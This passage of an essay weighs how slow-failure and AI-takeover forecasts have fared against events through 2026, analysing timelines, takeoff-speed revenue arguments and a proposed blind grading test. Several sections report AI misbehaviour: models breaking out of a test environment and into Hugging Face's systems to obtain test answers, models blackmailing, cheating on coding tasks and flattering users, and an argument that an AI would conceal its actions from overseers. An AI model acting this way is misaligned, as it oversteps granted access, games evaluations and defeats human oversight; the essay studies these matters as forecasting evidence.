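Dates have let the AI Futures Project revise its forecasts in ways anyone can follow. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its earlier model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. As of August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put his median at November 2027 and Lifland's at January 2030.

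The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. Their main reason was a report by the evaluation group METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone accounted for a speed-up of 1.7 times, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. If the 1.7 figure is right, that forecast has a Brier score of at least (0.04 − 1)² = 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1.

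It may not be right. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. If the true speed-up was at the low end, the event didn't happen, and a 4% forecast would score 0.0016, nearly perfect. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, so outsiders can't easily tell which score the forecasters deserve.

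In August the AI Futures Project admitted that it had never been very clear about whether the dates in its forecasts allowed for a deliberate slowdown, and decided that from then on they would assume none. If companies or governments hold AI back in 2027, the new forecast therefore won't count as wrong, because its assumption will not have held.

A grader of "AI 2027" will have to decide whether a superhuman AI researcher exists. Lifland and colleagues define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. No company is likely to face that choice, so the grader will have to judge what a company would have chosen.

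## Have slow-failure stories fared better than takeover stories?

Unlike *AI 2027*, most takeover stories have no dates. Readers have compared them with slow-failure stories anyway, and several think the gradual side is ahead. They usually compare Christiano with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects AI to kill everyone. The two have disagreed for years about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky has argued since the 2000s that a very fast takeoff will happen at some point, while Christiano long thought a slow one more likely.

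### The case for Christiano

The most detailed comparison is *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, by the pseudonymous writer lc. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published a list of 43 reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, and Paul Christiano replied a week later, accepting about half of it. lc reread both and still agreed with most of the list, but thought the four years since had been "kinder to Paul's predictions than to Eliezer's".

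lc credits Christiano with expecting that companies would train AI on large numbers of short tasks, and that the first big gains in science and engineering would come from people working closely with AI tools. Many of Yudkowsky's warnings concern what happens after a sharp jump in capability, and lc saw no such jump by spring 2026. lc also complained that Yudkowsky relies on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" without saying which systems qualify.

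A commenter replied to the post that the gap between Christiano and Yudkowsky wasn't huge. Christiano had lost a bet with Yudkowsky about how soon AI would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

In a 2025 forum discussion, a commenter who had reread part of the 2021 debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky similarly judged that Christiano looked "mildly better". Christiano had predicted more revenue and investment before human-level AI, and a smoother rise in coding ability. The commenter found it hard to be sure, partly because Yudkowsky had mostly avoided confident predictions.

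Another commenter objected that the test hadn't started. Christiano uses the same test for a slow takeoff as Pace did, which is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy usually grows by about 3%. Neither doubling had happened when the commenter wrote, or by late 2026, so there had been little chance to see which would come first. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found no large effects on GDP or employment so far.

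Some critics are harsher about takeover stories. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who thinks the forecasts of people who warn of AI doom have been wrong "nearly without exception". Mock's main complaint is that they treat politics as predictable and officials as game pieces. The criticism is reasonable, but it applies at least as well to Critch's production web, in which governments everywhere respond in much the same way.

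Mock's claim also doesn't fit forecasts of AI's abilities well. Todd scored 18 months of these forecasts and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had all underestimated AI's progress. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania more usefully separates predictions about AI's progress from predictions about its effects. He thinks people who predicted very fast improvement were right, but those who predicted that AI would transform the world haven't yet seen the growth or job losses they expected. His criticism also applies to slow-failure stories, in which AI must spread through the economy before people can lose control of it.

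### The revenue argument

In a 2023 exchange with Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, Christiano described his side's advantage in terms of revenue. On the slow view, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive, so their revenue must first pass through every smaller figure. On the fast view, the most they earn before then could be almost anything, and Christiano suggested a range from $10 million, which a few people in a basement might make, to $10 trillion.

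He then spread the fast view's probability evenly over those six orders of magnitude, so that each tenfold step got one-sixth. The probability that revenue reaches R dollars a year before a fast takeoff is then

P(R given fast) = (13 − log₁₀ R) / 6

The slow view gives the same event a probability of about 1, so the likelihood ratio in favour of slow takeoff is

6 / (13 − log₁₀ R)

At $1 billion this is 6/4, or 3/2. At $100 billion it is 6/2, or 3.

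Christiano guessed that revenue would be about $1 billion in 2023 and looked on track for $10 billion within two or three years, if not sooner. Revenue grew much faster. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. On Christiano's assumptions, someone who started with even odds on slow takeoff should now put it at 75%.

The choice of revenue figure barely changes the likelihood ratio. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) gives about $50 billion for OpenAI in September and $65 billion for Anthropic at the end of July, for a total of $115 billion. But the two companies count revenue differently, and investors who applied Anthropic's method to OpenAI had arrived at $70 billion, which would bring the total to $135 billion. The likelihood ratio is 3.1 with the lower total and 3.2 with the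 higher one. Anthropic's figure also doesn't depend on one unusually good month. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year.

The assumed spread matters much more. The table shows the likelihood ratio for slow takeoff at three revenue levels, depending on how a believer in fast takeoff spreads the probability.

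| Spread on the fast view | Ratio at $1 billion | Ratio at $100 billion | Ratio at $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion, even by order of magnitude | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| $10 million to $100 trillion, even by order of magnitude | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| $10 million to $1 trillion, even by order of magnitude | 1.7 | 5 | Fast view ruled out |
| $1 billion to $10 trillion, even by order of magnitude | 1 | 2 | 4 |
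| $1 trillion to $10 trillion, even by order of magnitude | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $10 million to $10 trillion, even by dollar | 1.0 | 1.01 | 1.1 |

Christiano was willing to raise the top of the range to $100 trillion, which lowers today's ratio to 2.3. Byrnes thought no reasonable person would have expected AI to stay below $1 billion. Translation alone is supposedly a $60 billion industry, and tourists were using bad machine translation in the 1990s. Starting the range at $1 billion gives a ratio of 2. If the fast view spreads its probability evenly over dollars, 99% of it lies above $100 billion, so the revenue so far is no evidence.

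Byrnes mainly objected that Christiano should not have chosen a spread at all. Byrnes expects a fast takeoff from a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, and he doesn't count language models as an early form of it. His belief about the later systems therefore gives no basis for predicting what language models will earn. He compared this to the conservation of energy, which doesn't predict the half-life of tritium. Nobody would assign the law an even spread from a femtosecond to the age of the universe, then count the measured half-life against it.

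Christiano answered that anyone making a claim about takeoff speed also has to make a claim about earlier AI. If language models transformed the world before Byrnes's new kind of AI arrived, that would be a slow takeoff. Someone who predicts a fast takeoff therefore has to set a limit on language models' impact. Christiano accepted that Byrnes could set that limit between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, in which case no smaller impact would count against his view. But he asked what principle would explain why language models could reach the first figure and not the second.

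Christiano is right that the fast view needs a ceiling, but as Byrnes says, someone else can't choose it for him. The ratio of 3 therefore depends on a guess about what other people believed. Believers in a fast takeoff could fix this by publishing their own spread now, before revenue reaches $1 trillion. Byrnes came fairly close to doing this. He expects language models to level off as assistants to skilled people, and thinks a different kind of system could then go from a known recipe to vastly superhuman ability in a couple of years or less. If language models keep replacing skilled people on a large scale, that will be evidence against his view.

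The revenue so far is also a small part of what the slow view predicts. AI revenue of $115 billion is roughly 0.1% of world output, which is more than $100 trillion a year. As Byrnes pointed out, the obvious part of Christiano's prediction has come true, but the controversial part requires revenue several hundred times larger.

Christiano's probability of slow takeoff seems to have fallen instead. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reported in 2022 that Christiano gave fast takeoff about one chance in three, or odds of 2 to 1 in favour of slow. Multiplying by 3 for the revenue evidence would make them 6 to 1. But a commenter under lc's post, who had just spoken to Christiano, said in 2026 that he now gave slow takeoff only 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. If both reports are accurate, other evidence must have shifted his odds towards fast takeoff by a factor of nine.

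The commenter doesn't say why, but the likely reason is that less and less time remains for a slow takeoff. If AI doubles world output in 2030 alone, the takeoff counts as slow only if output had already doubled over some earlier four-year period, and growth hasn't sped up yet. Rapid progress raises AI revenue, but it also brings the one-year doubling closer.

### How AI arrives and what happens next

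All of this concerns how AI arrives. In slow-failure stories, people also lose control gradually afterwards, and a slow takeoff wouldn't show that this happens. AI could arrive gradually and the outcome could still be good, or machines could seize the datacentres, as they do at the end of Christiano's 2021 story.

The table gives one set of beliefs, invented for illustration, about what follows each kind of takeoff.

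| Outcome | If takeoff is slow | If takeoff is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Slow failure | 20% | 5% |
| Takeover | 20% | 40% |
| Neither | 60% | 55% |

If slow and fast takeoff are equally likely, slow failure has a probability of 12.5% and takeover 30%. If the revenue argument raises the probability of slow takeoff to 75%, slow failure rises to 16.25% and takeover falls to 25%. The argument then triples the odds of slow takeoff but multiplies the odds of slow failure against takeover by less than 1.6, from 0.42 to 0.65. Takeover is still the more probable catastrophe, and it is still most likely that neither happens.

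Even that modest gain disappears when the comparison is with a takeover story that expects high revenue. Todd notes that *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. High revenue is evidence against a takeover that happens without warning, but *AI 2027* doesn't describe that kind of takeover.

Output may also be the wrong thing to measure. The abilities that let AI take influence from people don't have to be the ones that raise GDP, and companies can take years to put a new technology to use. People could pass a point of no return while GDP growth still looked normal. That would be a fast takeoff or no takeoff by Christiano's definition, but it could easily be a slow failure.

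### The record of the takeover side

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had left their closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face's chief executive called the incident "possibly the first of its kind", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

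Luke Muehlhauser, who has also studied Herbert Simon's old forecasts, thought the event had a lot in common with what AI safety writers had been predicting since the 2000s. He asked Anthropic's model Claude to read significant texts from before 2015, judge how prescient each one was, and identify which of its predictions were most clearly false. He then told Claude to check its findings and correct any mistakes.

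His summary was that Yudkowsky's 2006 draft of a paper on AI risk and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* were mostly right about the general nature of the problem but mostly wrong about the kind of technology involved. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Some of those drives have since appeared, though in systems unlike the ones Omohundro expected. The last text was a 2013 conversation between Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and three others. Claude judged Yudkowsky both the most wrong and the most prescient of the five.

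These assessments are weak evidence. Muehlhauser steered them very little, but he also didn't vet them. He ran the exercise because an event seemed to confirm the texts, which is a poor way to choose when to test them. Claude's training data probably included years of argument about these texts, so its assessments weren't independent of that argument. One of the speakers in 2013 was Dario Amodei, whose company later built Claude. The exercise also had no comparison group, such as papers of the same age by researchers who expected no trouble of this kind.

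A reader of *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post that credits the AI safety movement with foresight, suggested science fiction as a baseline, asking which ideas in Yudkowsky's latest book weren't already in *The Terminator*, *The Matrix*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* or *Dune*. Film-makers also expected machines to turn on people, so a takeover writer shouldn't get much credit for predicting that AI would disobey. Omohundro's claim does better by this standard, because it gives a reason to expect disobedience even from AI systems with harmless goals.

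The mistakes about technology are easier to see. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky expected a fast local jump in capability at some point, over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Read strictly, that prediction can't be proved wrong until someone builds such a system. But readers at the time reasonably took it to mean that AI would pass through the human range almost at once, and it has taken years. One defender pointed out in 2025 that the best language models could barely reason until December 2024, and two systems reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad eight months later. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. That progress is extremely fast by any ordinary standard, but much slower than weeks or hours.

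### Whether takeover stories can be wrong

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, see a more basic problem than a few wrong predictions. They criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The book argues that current training methods produce AI systems with alien preferences, and that these systems will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett and his co-authors object that a theory of training should predict something about existing systems. They call a theory that applies only to future superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable".

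Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence from current systems, such as models blackmailing people in tests, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all of these things, so this behavior is better evidence for human-like drives than for alien ones. They also note that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting against them.

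Several readers disagreed. One argued that some dangerous behaviour won't appear until systems are very capable, and that a sound argument about a future machine is still a reason to worry. This seems a good reply to anyone who would ignore the argument, but it also means the prediction can't be scored until such systems exist.

"Unfalsifiable" is a little too strong. If someone builds a superintelligence with today's methods and people survive, the book's title will be false, but that test comes too late to be useful. Responding to Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky also said he expected world output to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly. It has stayed on trend so far, but anyone who thinks AI is an ordinary technology would have predicted the same, so this result does very little to support his view.

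The charge would also fit much of Part I of *What failure looks like*, where "eventually" is as open-ended as "sufficiently powerful". Barnett and colleagues find it most reassuring that language models have become much more controllable because companies deployed them, noticed problems and fixed them. This evidence doesn't help slow-failure stories, although Christiano also expected repairs to work for a while. It mainly supports a third account, in which people keep finding and fixing the problems.

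### Why the slow side scores early

Yudkowsky's usual defence is that someone can know where a rocket will land without being able to predict its path. lc was unconvinced, because some of the people who disagree with Yudkowsky about the outcome did predict much of the path. Still, his defence explains why the two kinds of story have such different records. A slow-failure story describes the path, so a reader can check each stage, such as companies handing work to AI or voters demanding restrictions.

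A takeover story may predict few visible signs before the takeover. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that an AI system able to hide only 95% of what it was doing would do nothing suspicious, because it wouldn't want to get caught. A slightly better system, able to hide everything, would act. If he's right, people shouldn't expect a small takeover before the large one, and the years beforehand should look much like the early years of any successful technology.

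Counting hits therefore overstates how well slow-failure stories have done. Suppose a slow-failure writer makes ten independent early claims, each as likely as the shrinking occupations in the production web example (90% on the story, 80% under ordinary automation), and nine come true. The writer scores 90%, but the likelihood ratio against ordinary automation is only 1.125⁹ × 0.5 = 1.44. A takeover writer who made no early claims has no score and a ratio of 1, so the evidence for the two stories differs much less than counting hits would imply.

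Christiano acknowledged a similar imbalance in his revenue argument. If Alice thinks the world will end at a fixed time and Bob thinks it could end at any moment before then, every quiet day counts slightly against Bob, and only the end could count for him. Christiano thought this was unavoidable, and he's right, because someone who spreads a prediction over many possibilities has to lose a little each time one of them doesn't happen.

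Takeover writers can't count only the dramatic events. Suppose models had a 40% chance of breaking out of a test environment by 2026 if a takeover story was right, and a 20% chance otherwise. The July incident then doubles the odds in the story's favour, but reaching the end of the year without such an incident would have cut them by a quarter (0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75). Writers who used to say that quiet years prove nothing therefore can't claim the full factor of two now.

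The early matches between slow-failure stories and events are weak evidence that these stories have fared better than takeover stories, because the two mostly agree until late and no one has seen either ending. Comparisons of World3's scenarios with data had the same weakness.

### A matched test

A fair comparison would take the same number of setting, mechanism and outcome claims from each kind of story, use texts of about the same age, and grade all the claims at the same date. It would also compare each claim with a baseline forecast, so that graders could discount what anyone would have expected.

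The graders shouldn't know which side a claim came from. An editor could rewrite the claims in plain language and mix in some from an economist's forecast and a film script. One group of graders would estimate how probable each claim was under each account, and a separate group would check what happened without seeing those estimates. Blinding would be imperfect, since people who follow AI would recognise some of the claims. AI models would be worse blind graders because they have been trained on nearly everything in the debate.

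*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* grades the major predictions in an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected human-level AI by 2027. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. Keeping the last category separate stops a grader from counting an untested claim as a hit or a miss. It also helps that the scorecard states in advance what evidence would change each verdict.

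Nobody has run a blind test of this kind on slow-failure and takeover stories. The table is an unblinded attempt, so it deserves less trust than a blind test would. The slow-failure claims come from Christiano's 2019 post, and the takeover claims come from Yudkowsky's writing in 2021 and 2022. The cut-off is the end of November 2026.

| Claim | Side and type | Evidence so far | Rival baseline | Grade |
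|---|---|---|---|---|
| People overcome early problems with better measures and ad hoc restrictions | Slow failure, setting | Companies keep finding and patching faults | Expects the same | True so far, but hardly evidence |
| World output stays on trend until an abrupt end | Takeover, setting | No large effect on GDP | Expects the same, without the end | True so far, but hardly evidence |
| Machine learning widens the gap between easily measured goals and others | Slow failure, mechanism | AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check | Partly expects it | Partly supported |
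| Training produces AI with unintended goals that resists correction | Takeover, mechanism | Models break rules to finish tasks, but usually accept new instructions | Expects occasional faults that companies fix | Mixed |
| People lose any real ability to influence society's course | Slow failure, outcome | No agreed measure | Expects people to keep control | Too early |
| The first superintelligent AI kills everyone | Takeover, outcome | Nobody has built one | Expects people to survive | Too early |

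Slow-failure stories have described the setting of AI development slightly better than takeover stories have. The two claims in the table cancel out, but AI has arrived over several years and brought in a great deal of revenue, which fits Christiano's view better than a jump lasting weeks. This puts slow-failure stories ahead of the takeover stories of 2008, but the lead mostly disappears against *AI 2027*, which also expected AI to arrive over a few years. The AI Futures Project estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted. A grader should reverse this verdict if a system with little commercial history goes from ordinary to overwhelming ability within months.

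Neither side is clearly ahead on mechanism. Commenters under lc's post gave some support to Christiano's claim about measurement. One argued that it is much easier to get AI to perform well on tasks whose solutions people can check, and that this mostly hurts safety because the most important alignment research is hard to check. lc disagreed about the consequences, since companies can also train models on short, checkable pieces of safety work, such as spotting when another model has cheated. Anyone familiar with ordinary machine learning would expect some of this gap, so it favours slow failure only slightly.

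The takeover side has more dramatic evidence, but it is mixed. lc notes that current agents take on all sorts of tasks and don't resist when someone changes their instructions, which is the opposite of what many people feared. The one published exception lc could recall was a 2024 experiment that researchers had set up to provoke resistance. The July incident can't help anyone choose between the two stories, because it supports both. The models acquired access that nobody had given them, which looks like good evidence for Omohundro, but they did it to get a better result on a test, which is also a very clear case of getting what you measure.

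Better evidence would have to distinguish between the two mechanisms. Takeover stories would gain support if a model kept its own goal through retraining and hid it from its developers. Slow-failure stories would gain support if well-funded auditors lost track of what automated companies were doing even though no AI system was hiding anything. A grader could define both tests now and check them at the end of 2029.

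Neither kind of story can be scored on its outcome yet, but takeover stories will be easier to score. At the end of 2029 it will be clear whether AI has killed everyone or openly seized power, while people may well still be arguing about whether they have lost their influence. If superintelligence exists by then and people are alive and apparently in charge, takeover writers' clearest prediction will have failed, but slow-failure writers will be able to say that this is roughly what they expected.
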